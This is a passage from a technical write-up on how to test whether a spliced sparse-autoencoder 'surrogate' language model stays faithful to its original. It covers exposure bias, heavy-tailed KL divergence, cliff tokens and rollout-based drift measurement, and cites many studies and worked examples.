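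He and colleagues measured it by changing the prefix. If the theory were right, a model should continue real text much better than its own, and the difference should grow with the length of the prefix. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and compared its continuations of both kinds of prefix. Automatic quality scores differed by about 1% or less. Human raters scored continuations of real text about 1% higher for quality and 3% higher for consistency with the context, and neither difference clearly grew as the prefix lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. The model even wrote fairly good text after prefixes whose words had been shuffled, and the shuffling mattered less as the model wrote more. He and colleagues call this self-recovery.

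One of their experiments is close to a surrogate test. They treated a 16-layer transformer as the ground truth and trained a 4-layer one on text sampled from it. They then measured the distance between the two models' next-token distributions on prefixes generated by each model. The total variation distance was at most 1% greater on the small model's prefixes than on the large one's, and it didn't grow with length. Shuffling the prefixes nearly doubled the distance by a related measure.

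This is encouraging, but the small model was a poor copy of the large one everywhere (its perplexity on real text was 84, compared with 24 for the large one), so it had little accuracy to lose. A surrogate that starts very close to its original could lose far more in relative terms.

He and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to doubt that exposure bias is severe, but it may not apply to splices. They built a toy model that writes A too often and predicts badly only after A, so its error is 1.8 times as large on its own prefixes as on prefixes from the data. They argue that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model, because a model that predicts better after B was probably trained on more B and would therefore write B more often. A spliced surrogate's token probabilities depend partly on reconstruction errors, which may push it toward contexts where it predicts badly. In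 the door example, they push it toward "open", where its predictions are worst.

Self-recovery also mostly restores fluency. If a surrogate writes "The door was open" where the original would have written something different, it can continue in perfect English and closely match the original's predictions in that context, but the text will still describe an open door.

Arora and colleagues used a different measure and reached a different conclusion. Their model was the smallest GPT-2, their expert was a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and they generated continuations of up to 512 tokens from 20,000 prompts. At each position they calculated the KL from the expert to the model, but on prefixes that the model had written. Their total is therefore a hybrid of the two sequence KLs. It exceeded what the same model would accumulate on the expert's kind of text by 39% when sampling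 at a temperature of 1, 61% with greedy decoding and 70% with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and picks the most probable. This excess grew almost linearly with length, so the accumulated error grew almost quadratically.

This curve is quadratic in shape but far below the worst case in Ross and Bagnell's bound. An excess of 70% means the total is 1.7 times what it would be without accumulation, whereas the worst case would be about 500 times. (The bound doesn't strictly apply, since it assumes that the loss at each step is at most 1, and KL has no maximum.) Both experiments are therefore much closer to quick recovery than to no recovery. They disagree about whether the effect grows with length, perhaps because Arora and colleagues used texts several times longer and a measure that a few very bad predictions can dominate. Their model also hadn't been trained on the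 expert's output, whereas the 4-layer model had.

### Does better training remove the problem?

Foster and colleagues challenged the belief that behavior cloning must get worse with length. The older analysis counts wrong decisions at each step. They instead analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which is what language models use, and measured the distance between whole trajectories:

*D*² = Σ (√*P*(*y*) − √*Q*(*y*))²

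This is the squared Hellinger distance, which behaves somewhat like total variation. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

*D*² ≤ 2 ln(*N*/δ) / *n*

where *n* is the number of training trajectories and *N* is the number of models that the learner can choose from. Length doesn't appear in the formula. For an expert that always makes the same decision in the same situation, the loss in performance is then at most four times *D*² times the largest possible total score.

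The proof avoids the quadratic growth by using the probability that two trajectories differ anywhere, instead of counting differences step by step. This probability is the same whether the expert or the learner chooses the actions, so the proof needs no separate term for errors in situations the learner reaches.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The expert has to be among the models that the learner can represent.
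- The learner has to use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do, or *N* grows with length.
- The total score has to stay within a fixed range, as with a pass or fail for the whole answer. If every token earns its own point, the possible loss grows with length again.

Experts that choose at random, like a language model at a temperature of 1, also need more training data for the same accuracy.

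The learner's shortfall didn't grow significantly with length in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. It did grow in the one language task, which was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the growth to longer sequences requiring a more complex model.

A spliced surrogate fails the first assumption, since a sparse dictionary can't reproduce the original's activations exactly. Its parts are also usually trained on reconstruction error instead of log loss. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that can't represent the expert, such as a weaker model distilled from a powerful one. It constructs cases where the best available model has a squared distance of at most ε² from the expert, but training on log loss picks one whose squared distance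 grows in proportion to ε² times the sequence length, until it reaches a constant. Any training objective that adds up losses token by token can have this problem. A method that compares whole sequences avoids it in principle, but needs far too much computation to be practical.

The two surrogates with a sequence KL of 4 nats show how this can happen. One had lost 4% of the original's answers and was at a distance of 0.04 from it, while the other differed slightly at every token and was at a distance of about 0.84. If the second surrogate improved to 3.9 nats, anyone choosing by KL would pick it, although most of its text would be distinguishable from the original's. Log loss penalises near-zero probabilities so heavily that a surrogate with small errors everywhere can score better than one with a single rare omission.

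These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues describe an exception. If the best available model is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence, Σ (*P* − *Q*)²/*Q*, log loss again gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on length. That condition is hard to meet. At a single word, the surrogate that gave "red" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1 has a chi-squared divergence of 9.8, compared with 0.18 for the surrogate that favored "open".

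### Must accuracy decay exponentially?

A simpler argument is that any model that writes one token at a time will almost certainly go wrong in a long output. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, the chance that *T* tokens are all right is (1 − *e*)^*T*, so a 1% error rate leaves a 37% chance after 100 tokens and almost none after 1,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the argument to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. It still appears in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), which states that a model can't take back an early error and that gaps in log probability add up token by token, distorting probabilities exponentially.

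The part about log probabilities follows from the chain rule. At a sequence KL of 4 nats, a typical continuation by the original is about *e*⁴, or 55, times less likely under the surrogate than under the original. But the probability of one exact text always shrinks exponentially with length, even under the model that wrote it, and most tasks have many acceptable answers. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) therefore states the objection for tasks with a single correct response. It also gives the standard reply that any distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, so generating one token at a time doesn't by itself prevent a model from being right. This reply concerns what a perfect model could do, so it offers little reassurance when testing an imperfect surrogate.

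The formula also holds only if the error rate is the same everywhere. Suppose a surrogate never errs on half of its prompts and errs on 2% of tokens on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, so the formula gives 0.7% as the share of 500-token outputs without errors, but the true share is 50%.

Arbuzov and colleagues build their alternative on differences between tokens. They cite a study that found that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and propose that these key tokens carry most of the risk:

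*P*(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)^*k* × (1 − *e*_non)^(*n*−*k*)

Here *k* is the number of key tokens among *n*, and *e*_non, the error rate for the rest, approaches zero as context accumulates. If *k* stops growing, the risk of an error stops growing too. With 20 key tokens and an error rate of 1% on each, an output of any length is correct 82% of the time.

Their evidence doesn't establish that *k* stops growing, though. If 9% of tokens are key tokens at every length, a 1,000-token text has 90 and a 10,000-token text has 900. The chance of being correct then falls from 40% to 0.01%, which is still exponential decay, only slower. Arbuzov and colleagues present the slower growth of *k* as a hypothesis, and acknowledge that nobody has measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

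In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) defends a more careful version of the exponential decay claim. He defines sequence fidelity as the probability that an output is within a chosen tolerance of the target. The distance from the target can be the number of failed software tests or a difference in meaning. If each new token has a probability of at least ε of exceeding the tolerance by itself, fidelity after *L* tokens is at most e^(−ε*L*), and earlier errors can lower this limit further. For ε = 0.001 and 500 tokens, the limit is 0.61.

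Majumdar's assumptions already contain much of this conclusion. They require that extending two texts never brings them closer, so an error can't be undone. This is reasonable if distance measures exact wording, but a model solving a math problem may correct a mistake two lines later. Measuring distance by meaning keeps paraphrases from counting as errors, but a later correction still can't reduce the distance.

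Majumdar also argues that errors stay local in code, where tokens depend mostly on their neighbors, but spread through poetry, where tokens depend on the whole text. His theorem shows that the extra decay is at least exponential when dependence is spread throughout the text and at most exponential when it is local. This supports his argument only weakly, because both bounds allow exponential decay.

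He also shows that a checker that finds and repairs errors during generation can only slow the decay. He expects it to work better for code than for poetry, where an error may not be visible until later. The original model is the natural checker for a surrogate, but if it repairs the text, the text no longer shows what the surrogate writes alone.

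## Rare tokens with very large divergence

A mean KL of 0.02 nats per token can come from small differences at every position or from very large differences at a few. In the second case, the per-token KL is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare large values contribute much of the average. Surrogates with the same mean can therefore behave differently in a rollout, and a short test can miss the difference.

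### Two surrogates with the same mean

Suppose that at 499 out of 500 tokens, the original model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two words. At the remaining token, which can fall anywhere, it assigns one word a probability close to 1.

Surrogate A copies the near-certain tokens exactly but treats every fair-coin choice as 60/40. Its KL at each of these choices is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204 nats

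Surrogate B matches the original exactly at every fair-coin choice. At the near-certain token, it gives the original's word a probability of 1 in 27,000 and puts nearly all the remaining probability on a word the original would almost never write. The KL at that token is ln 27,000, or 10.2 nats. This also averages 0.0204 nats per token over 500 tokens, so by the chain rule both surrogates reach a sequence KL of about 20 nats after 1,000 tokens.

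Under maximal coupling, A's text first differs from the original's after about 10 tokens, at a word that the original would have written half the time. B's text matches the original's for about 500 tokens on average, then includes a word that the original would almost never write. For 50-token answers, B's text is identical to the original's 90% of the time, compared with less than 1% for A. But all of A's answers may be ones the original could easily have given, while one in ten of B's contains a word that is very unlikely under the original.

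### Why one token can count for so much

KL has no upper limit. It grows as the surrogate's probability for a token that the original might generate approaches zero, and it is infinite if that probability is exactly zero. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) excludes the infinite case in its definition. In theory, the softmax never gives exactly zero, but a tester can create zeros by accident, for example by using top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens up to a chosen total probability. A tester looking for rare tokens with very large divergence should calculate KL before any such truncation.

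Ordinary training discourages these errors. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) explains that log loss penalises them so heavily that models learn to leave some probability on unexpected words. The reconstruction error used to train a transcoder penalises errors of the same size equally, even if one leaves the prediction unchanged and another nearly rules out the expected word.

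Total variation can't exceed 1, so B's error counts only ten times as much as one of A's 60/40 choices. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL from each model to an equal mixture of both, can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, uses this measure partly to keep extreme values from dominating its averages. The measure makes sense for describing typical positions, but it would hide most of the difference between a 1-nat error and a 10-nat one.

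The direction of the KL also matters. Suppose the surrogate *Q* moves half its probability to a word that the original *P* would write one time in a million, and leaves the other words in their original proportions. KL(*P*‖*Q*), the usual direction, is only 0.69 nats, because the surrogate still gives the original's words half their usual probability. KL(*Q*‖*P*) is 6.2 nats. The usual direction is more sensitive to words the surrogate has lost, and the reverse to words it has added. A tester who cares about rollouts should look at both, since writing an added word leads the surrogate to text the original would be unlikely to produce.

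### Looking for a tail

Calculating these statistics takes almost no extra work once a tester has the per-token values:

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean KL | 0.0204 | 0.0204 |
| Median KL | 0.0204 | 0 |
| 99th percentile of KL | 0.0204 | 0 |
| 99.9th percentile of KL | 0.0204 | 10.2 |
| Share of total KL in the top 1% of tokens | 1% | 100% |
| Mean Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.0051 | 0.0014 |
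| Mean total variation distance | 0.1 | 0.002 |

A mean KL far above the median is the simplest warning sign. The 99th percentile can miss the problem, as it does here, because B's errors occur at only 0.2% of positions. Measuring the share of total KL that comes from the top 1% of positions doesn't require guessing the right percentile. For comparison, that share would be 5.6% if KL followed an exponential distribution, which isn't heavy-tailed.

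A log-log plot of the share of positions with a KL above *x*, against *x*, shows the shape of the tail. If the tail follows a power law, in which the share is proportional to *x*^−α, the points form a straight line with a slope of −α. When α is 2, doubling *x* cuts the share to a quarter, and in a pure power law the top 1% of tokens would account for 10% of the total KL. At α = 1.5, they would account for 22%. At 1 or below, the theoretical mean is infinite, so the measured mean tends to keep rising as the test gets longer. An exponential distribution curves downward on this plot. A tail can also dominate the mean without following a power law. B's plot, for example, would be flat at 0.2% and then drop straight down at 10.2 nats.

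A quantity that takes finitely many values can't strictly be heavy-tailed, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) points out about reward models, which score text for use in training. The paper calls such a quantity effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. One of its checks is the Hill estimator, which estimates α from the *k* largest values. If the tail is a power law, the estimate should stabilize as *k* changes. The estimate didn't stabilize for one reward model's scores, so this check gave no evidence of a heavy tail.

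### How a test can miss the tail

These statistics only help if the test text contains the rare errors. B has a 1 in 500 chance of an error at each token, so the chance that a 1,000-token test contains none is

(1 − 1/500)^1,000 = 0.135

The surrogate would therefore look perfect in about 13.5% of such tests. Another 27% would include one error and give half the true mean, while 14% would include at least four and give at least twice the true mean. A tester would need about 2,300 tokens for a 99% chance of seeing at least one error, and about 50,000 to measure the mean with a standard error of 10%, whereas for A a single fair-coin choice gives the right answer.

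A tester who finds no large errors in 1,000 independent positions can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below 0.3%. At 10.2 nats each, errors at a 0.3% rate would add 0.03 nats to the mean, which is more than B's entire score.

Real positions aren't independent, and this can make the problem much worse. Suppose B makes no errors in 49 out of 50 texts and 100 errors in the other, perhaps because that text contains computer code. With 1,000 tokens per text, the overall rate is still 1 in 500. But a test on ten randomly chosen texts misses every error 82% of the time, even though it covers 10,000 tokens. The number of different texts matters more here than the number of tokens, so a tester should calculate uncertainty by resampling whole texts.

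### What spliced autoencoders show

The evidence from real autoencoders points more toward widespread errors than toward a few outliers. Wes Gurnee spliced autoencoders into the residual stream of GPT-2 small, one layer at a time, and measured KL on about 2 million tokens. He also replaced each activation with a random point at the same distance from it as the reconstruction. The reconstructions raised KL 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. For autoencoders on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. The whole distribution of KL values had shifted upward, so a few extreme tokens didn't cause the higher mean.

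However, this doesn't rule out a heavy tail in the KL. The random errors could have had one too, and doubling every value would leave the top 1% with the same share of the total. In a test of individual tokens with 500 random points for each, many reconstructions did about as much damage as the average random point, but many others did far more.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment and confirmed the gap, but argue that the random points were an unfair comparison. Gurnee gave every direction an equal chance, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim instead generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference between each pair as the direction of the error. These errors generally raised KL about as much as the reconstructions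 did, although the match varied by layer. Autoencoder errors therefore don't seem unusually harmful for their size. Lee and Heimersheim mostly compared mean KL, which they acknowledge may oversimplify the results, so their comparison provides little evidence about rare tokens.

Large reconstruction errors are also partly predictable. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on about 247,000 activations. A linear function of the original activation explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the squared size of the error at each token in their main tests, though less in the first and last few layers. Larger and smaller autoencoders also mostly reconstructed the same contexts poorly.

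With little compute, a tester can use a small autoencoder to find contexts where a large one is likely to have high error. A linear formula can flag such positions in new text. But even if a larger dictionary reduces the average error, it may still do worst on the same contexts. Activation error is also only a rough guide to KL.

Looking for rare words isn't a reliable way to find the tokens with large divergence. In Gurnee's data, a token's frequency had almost no correlation with how much the reconstruction's KL exceeded that of random errors. Rare words could still have a high KL if the original model is sensitive to any disturbance at those tokens. Engels and colleagues found that the token's identity predicted error size much less well than the full activation did, except in the first few layers. Fehlauer and colleagues found higher KL on rare tokens and on content words such as nouns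 and verbs, but they compared Pythia models retrained with different seeds, not surrogates.

### Ten-nat errors in simulated latents

Extreme values did appear when EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested whether written descriptions of an autoencoder's latents are accurate enough to replace its encoder. EleutherAI gave Llama 3.1 8B the description of a latent and a passage of text, and had it predict whether the latent was active at the last token. The group then used these predictions to choose the latents for a reconstruction in layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, and compared the resulting next-token predictions with the original model's on 1,000 prompts.

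With the basic descriptions, Llama found only about 40% of the active latents. Even when it found more than half, missing some of the most active ones could produce a KL above 10 nats. If the original puts all its probability on one word, a KL that high means the surrogate gives that word a probability of less than 1 in 22,000.

The test was also easier than a real replacement would be, because EleutherAI supplied the correct activation values and didn't let Llama switch on latents that should have been inactive. The autoencoder had 131,000 latents, with about 50 active at a time, so wrongly activating 10% of the inactive ones would have added about 13,000 active latents.

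Because the KL values varied so much, EleutherAI reported the median and interquartile range. These summarize a typical prompt well, but they leave out the failures that would matter most in a rollout. If 10-nat errors affected a tenth of positions, they would add 1 nat to the mean while barely changing the median. A tester should also report the mean and the upper percentiles.

This evidence is about text descriptions used in place of an encoder, and an ordinary autoencoder had a much narrower spread of KL in the same comparison. But it shows that a surrogate can get most of its active parts right and still fail completely on a particular token.

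### Tokens that decide an answer

The position with the largest KL isn't necessarily the one that most affects the answer. Most studies of which tokens determine an answer have used math problems, where answers are easy to check, and ordinary models rather than spliced surrogates.

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for tokens after which a model's chance of reaching the correct answer drops sharply. Seven models each wrote one solution to each of 230 problems. The model then generated 64 new continuations from each token position, and the share that reached the correct answer was taken as its chance of success at that point. To count as a cliff, a drop had to exceed 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling noise, which in practice meant at least 18 points. They found 709 cliff tokens in the 1,610 solutions, but only 202 when they raised the 10-point base to 20.

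In one example, a model factoring 1,092 wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3, and most continuations from there gave the wrong answer. To test whether these tokens caused failures, Ko and colleagues took incorrect solutions and generated new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school arithmetic, 60% of the continuations from before the token were correct, compared with 23% from after it. Still, 32% of all solutions with a cliff token ended correctly, often because the model corrected its mistake.

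A small KL at a cliff token can matter. Suppose a surrogate of Llama-3.1-8B moves 10 percentage points of probability onto the cliff token, taking it proportionally from the alternatives, and otherwise continues as the original would. Its success rate from that point would fall by at least 3.7 points (a tenth of the difference between 60% and 23%). If this changed a 50/50 choice to 60/40, the KL would be 0.0204 nats, the same as for each of A's choices. More than half of the original's cliff tokens weren't its most probable choice, compared with 5% of its tokens overall, so cliff tokens often occur where the model is uncertain.

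For Qwen3-8B, by contrast, nearly half of the cliff tokens were ones the model was almost certain to write. A surrogate with a 10-nat error at such a token might avoid the original's mistake and solve more problems despite being a worse copy, so a tester can't judge fidelity by accuracy alone.

*Sparse but Critical* also supports the idea that large divergences matter most. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. On text written by a trained version, that version and the base model made nearly the same predictions at more than 83% of positions for one training method and more than 98% for the other. The Qwen Pilot Team then had the base model write solutions to problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, but took tokens from the trained model wherever the divergence was large.

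With the more conservative training method, replacing about 38 of the base model's tokens per solution, or 4%, with the trained model's choices raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. Inserting about 29 base-model tokens per solution into the trained model's output lowered its accuracy to 8%. In the first test, the base model still chose every token where the divergence was small, so those differences contributed little to the accuracy gap. Most of the replacement tokens at the large divergences were plausible, unlike B's absurd word, and many would look interchangeable with the originals to a human reader.

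Many differences don't affect the answer. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled to imitate such models. On 7.6 million tokens written by the larger model, the two models' top choices differed 10.8% of the time. The larger model then continued from each alternative to the end of the sentence, and another language model judged that the meaning or reasoning had changed in fewer than half of these cases, or 4.9% of all tokens.

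That is still about 180 changes in an average response of 3,600 tokens, yet the two models gave different final answers to only 45% of AIME questions, so a change of this kind does not always alter the final answer. In a small test, the larger model chose 3% of the tokens and the smaller model chose the rest. Together they solved 16 of the 17 questions that the larger model had solved alone.

In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a test that comes closer to B's errors, because it forces a wrong choice even where the model is confident. They took correct solutions, replaced each token in turn with the model's second and third choices, and let the model finish. They called a token critical if both replacements led to a wrong answer. Often, less than 12% of tokens were critical. At the other positions, at least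 one replacement still led to the right answer. B's word could be much less plausible than a second or third choice, so it might cause more damage.

These experiments change one token and then let an intact model continue, whereas a splice keeps distorting the activations. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) tested a more lasting disturbance by suppressing the stored activations of one seemingly unimportant prompt word in Qwen-3.5-4B for the whole response. The reasoning changed substantially in 29.4% of the affected responses, and the final answer changed in 23.0%. Wrong answers became right more often (13.5%) than right answers became wrong (4.6%), and the net change in accuracy was much smaller than the share of answers that changed.

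A tester therefore needs to check the positions with the highest KL and the positions where the original's answer is most at risk. The search for cliff tokens by Ko and colleagues took 4,047 hours of GPU time, but they released the results for all seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 4B. Anyone with a surrogate of one of these models can run it on the published solutions and compare its probabilities with the original's at the known cliff tokens, without generating any text.

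## Measuring drift on text the models generate

Fixed-text scores, including checks at known cliff tokens, use no newly generated text, so they don't show how the surrogate's predictions drift as it continues from its own output. To measure that drift, a tester has both models continue the same prompts, then compares their predictions along both sets of continuations.

### Setting up the rollouts

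The prompts and rollout lengths should match the surrogate's intended use, and there should be many different prompts. One rollout on each of 1,000 prompts gives a more precise average than ten rollouts on each of 100, because rollouts from the same prompt tend to resemble each other. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) address the similar problem of checking whether a company that serves a model is running the version it advertises. They generated up to 512 tokens from each of 2,000 chat prompts, or about a million tokens for every setup they tested.

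Either model can stop early by producing an end marker. The marker counts as a token like any other, and the positions after it add nothing to the total.

For KL, it is simplest to sample at a temperature of 1 with no truncation, because the chain rule only holds if the text comes from the same distributions that the tester compares. A tester who samples at a temperature of 0.7, for example, should divide both models' logits by 0.7 before calculating KL. Greedy rollouts need different measures.

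The tester must also decide where the splice begins. If it covers the prompt, the surrogate processes the prompt using its own reconstructions, as it would if it ran in place of the original. If it begins at the first generated token, the original processes the prompt, and the surrogate's attention layers use the original's undistorted activations for those tokens. The first generated token then comes from the original's distribution, because a model predicts it from the last token of the prompt.

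Starting the splice after the prompt separates errors in generating text from errors in processing the prompt. But divergence can then rise with position simply because a growing share of the context has passed through the splice. If the surrogate will run alone, the splice should cover the prompt. Comparing that run with a second one that starts the splice after the prompt shows how much of the error comes from processing the prompt.

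### Scoring every rollout under both models

Once both models have generated their rollouts, the tester runs every text, with its prompt, through both models and calculates KL in both directions at each position. The splice has to begin where it began during generation. This step is faster than generation because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues note that throughput is often three to five times higher.

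All the probabilities should come from this scoring pass, not from the generation step. During generation, a model usually reuses stored activations from earlier tokens, and *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) found that the same model's predictions can differ depending on whether it reuses them.

The results fill a four-cell table. The numbers in brackets are the two-word totals for the door example, in which the surrogate writes "open" too often and predicts badly after it.

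| Text written by | KL(*P*‖*Q*) | KL(*Q*‖*P*) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Words the surrogate has lost, in contexts the original reaches (0.247) | Words the surrogate has added, in contexts the original reaches (0.250) |
| Surrogate | Words the surrogate has lost, in contexts it reaches by itself (0.345) | Words the surrogate has added, in contexts it reaches by itself (0.348) |

Only the top left and bottom right cells are sequence KLs. The other two combine one model's text with the other model's direction, as Arora and colleagues did.

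The mixed cells let a tester change the text and the direction separately. In the door example, changing the text (moving down a column) raises the total by about 40%, while changing the direction (moving across a row) makes almost no difference. With only the two sequence KLs, a tester would see a rise from 0.247 to 0.348 but couldn't tell whether the text or the direction had caused it.

KL on the surrogate's text can be low even when the surrogate behaves differently from the original. If the surrogate starts repeating one sentence, both models may soon predict the next repetition with near certainty, so their KL falls almost to zero for the rest of the rollout, even though the original might never have started the loop. KL(*Q*‖*P*) does include the models' disagreement about starting the loop, but only at the few tokens where it began, and these may barely change the average over a long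 text. If KL falls late in the surrogate's rollouts, it's worth checking whether the text has become repetitive.

### Estimating sequence KL

Nobody can calculate sequence KL exactly for two neural language models, because the sum covers every possible text. Testers estimate it from samples, and there are two obvious ways to do so. Both start with *M* rollouts from the original. The first adds up the log ratios of the tokens that the original happened to write:

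sequence KL ≈ (1/*M*) Σ ln [*P*(token) / *Q*(token)]

The sum runs over every position in every rollout, and each probability depends on the text before it. The second uses the same rollouts but replaces each log ratio with the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at that prefix:

sequence KL ≈ (1/*M*) Σ KL(*P*‖*Q*)

For the opposite direction, the tester uses the surrogate's rollouts and swaps *P* and *Q*.

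Both estimates are right on average, but the first is noisier. After "The door was", the log ratio is 0.405 if the original writes "locked", −0.511 if it writes "open" and 0 if it writes "red". Weighted by how often the original writes each word, these values average 0.090, with a standard deviation of 0.41, more than four times the average. A tester would need about 2,100 draws to get the standard error down to a tenth of the true value, while the exact calculation gives 0.090 the first time.

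The exact KL also takes fewer rollouts to detect words that the surrogate gives far too little probability. One of the earlier surrogates gave "red" a probability of 0.001 where the original gives it 0.1. The exact KL shows this difference in every rollout that reaches this context, while the log ratio shows it only in the roughly one in ten where the original writes "red".

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, proved that the exact version has the same expected value as the log-ratio version and never a higher variance. It also can't be negative, unlike an average of log ratios. They used both to estimate the KL between a GPT-2 model before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews, with 512 prompts. The sequence KL was 6.76. With one rollout per prompt, the estimate's standard deviation was 0.16 using log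 ratios and 0.11 using exact KL, so the exact version needs about half as many rollouts for the same precision. It adds little computation, since both models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary anyway.

Code from a reinforcement learning library may use a third formula, which adds *Q*(text)/*P*(text) − 1 to each log ratio to keep the result from going negative. In the same test, this formula gave an average of 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The ratio can be very large for texts to which *Q* assigns a much higher probability than *P* does, and Amini and colleagues attribute the error in the average to numerical instability.

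Computing KL exactly at each step removes the noise from sampling the next token, but the estimate still varies with the contexts the rollouts happen to reach. If the surrogate fails only in contexts that one rollout in a thousand enters, the test still needs thousands of rollouts to detect the failure.

### Divergence by position

A single total doesn't show whether the surrogate diverges at a steady rate or gets worse as it writes, so the tester averages the per-token KL at each position over all rollouts, groups the positions into bins of perhaps 25 or 50 tokens and plots the result. The line is flat if the rate is constant and rises if later tokens diverge more than earlier ones. A plot of the running total is less suitable because it rises even at a constant rate, and only an upward bend would be a sign that the divergence is getting worse.

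The line may rise even if the surrogate's own words aren't the cause, because some surrogates get worse as the context gets longer, whatever the text. The same plot for the original's rollouts serves as a control. If both lines rise together, length is the likely cause. If the gap between them widens, the surrogate is reaching contexts where it matches the original less well.

The line can also bend because some answers end early. If short answers stop at token 100, the later bins contain only prompts that call for long answers, and the surrogate may match the original less well on those prompts. A tester can check this by plotting only the rollouts that reach the last bin.

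*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example of this kind of plot. The researchers studied a model with 78.5 million parameters that generates the messages traders send to an exchange. They took 4,096 stretches of real trading in Google's stock and had the model continue each one for 500 messages. At each position, they pooled the generated tokens from all 4,096 continuations into one distribution, did the same for the real messages, and calculated the KL divergence between the two. To make easy and hard positions comparable, they divided the result by the entropy of the real distribution, a measure of its unpredictability. Divergence was 3.1 times as high in the last 25 messages as in the first 25. Comparing real data with real data in the same way gave a flat line, so the method itself hadn't produced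 the rise.

This study compares a model with market data, not a surrogate with its original, so the figure of 3.1 does not measure how fast a spliced model drifts. Its measure also differs from per-token KL. Bismuth and colleagues had to pool because a market has no next-token probabilities. Pooling can hide differences. If the original writes "locked" on one prompt and "open" on another, and the surrogate does the reverse, their pooled distributions are identical. Someone testing a surrogate has both models, so they can calculate the KL at each prefix directly.

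A tester should report the level of divergence in the first bin as well as its growth, because a surrogate could get a better growth ratio just by being worse at the start. In the study, the researchers retrained the trading model in several ways, and one version's divergence grew especially slowly. But it started 75% higher than the untrained version's, and by message 500 its total was only 1% lower.

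### The first mismatch

Before full-distribution comparisons became common, *Divergent Token Metrics* (Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues, 2023) proposed two simpler measures for quantized and pruned models. For both, the original model generates a continuation with greedy decoding, and the compressed model then processes that text in a single pass. The first divergent token is the first position where the compressed model's most likely token differs from the original's. The share of divergent tokens is the fraction of all positions where the two differ, which is how often someone would have to correct the compressed model to keep it on the original's text.

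These measures can reveal differences that barely affect the loss. Converting Llama-2-7B to 8-bit numbers with a standard method raised its perplexity (*e* to the power of the loss) from 5.472 to 5.505, an added loss of only 0.006 nats per token. Yet its text first differed from the original's after about 36 tokens on average, and after 11 with one 4-bit method. In one case, after a prompt ending in "The church was", the original continued with "built in the Gothic Revival style", while the 8-bit version continued with "originally located on 25th Street" and described a different history.

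The first mismatch can come early even when the KL is small, or late when it is large, because it also depends on how close the original's top two words are in probability. A slight disturbance can swap them if their probabilities are 0.36 and 0.35, but it takes a large error if they are 0.9 and 0.05. *The Illusion of Equivalence* compared one model with itself and found that early mismatches depended on how close the choice was, not on the size of the KL. Deiseroth and colleagues could reliably predict agreement from a wide gap between the top two words, but a narrow gap didn't reliably predict disagreement. It helps to record the original's gap at each mismatch so that near ties don't count the same as serious errors.

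After the first mismatch, the two rollouts have different contexts, so a direct comparison can't separate new errors from effects of the first one. Adding a single word also shifts all the words after it. If the original writes "locked so she knocked" and the surrogate writes "firmly locked so she knocked", a word-by-word comparison gives a mismatch at every position.

In their measures, Deiseroth and colleagues avoid this problem by rescoring the original's rollout under the surrogate. Both models then have the same context at every position, so an earlier mismatch can't cause a later one. In the door example, the two greedy rollouts ("locked so she knocked" and "open so she entered") differ at two of four words. If the surrogate's top choices after "locked" agree with the original's, rescoring finds one mismatch, at "locked", and shows that "entered" wasn't a separate error.

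Testing contexts that only the surrogate reaches requires rescoring the surrogate's greedy rollout with the original. The first divergent token is at the same position whichever model's rollout is used, since the two texts are identical up to that point, but the share of divergent tokens can differ. If the share is higher on the surrogate's text, the tokens it generates are leading to contexts where the models disagree more often.

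### What the original differs from itself by

Some of the measured drift would appear even if the surrogate were perfect. One source is sampling, which makes the original's own rollouts differ from each other. Sampling also affects the cells of the table, since each batch of rollouts reaches different contexts. Generating a second batch from the original with new seeds shows how large these effects are.

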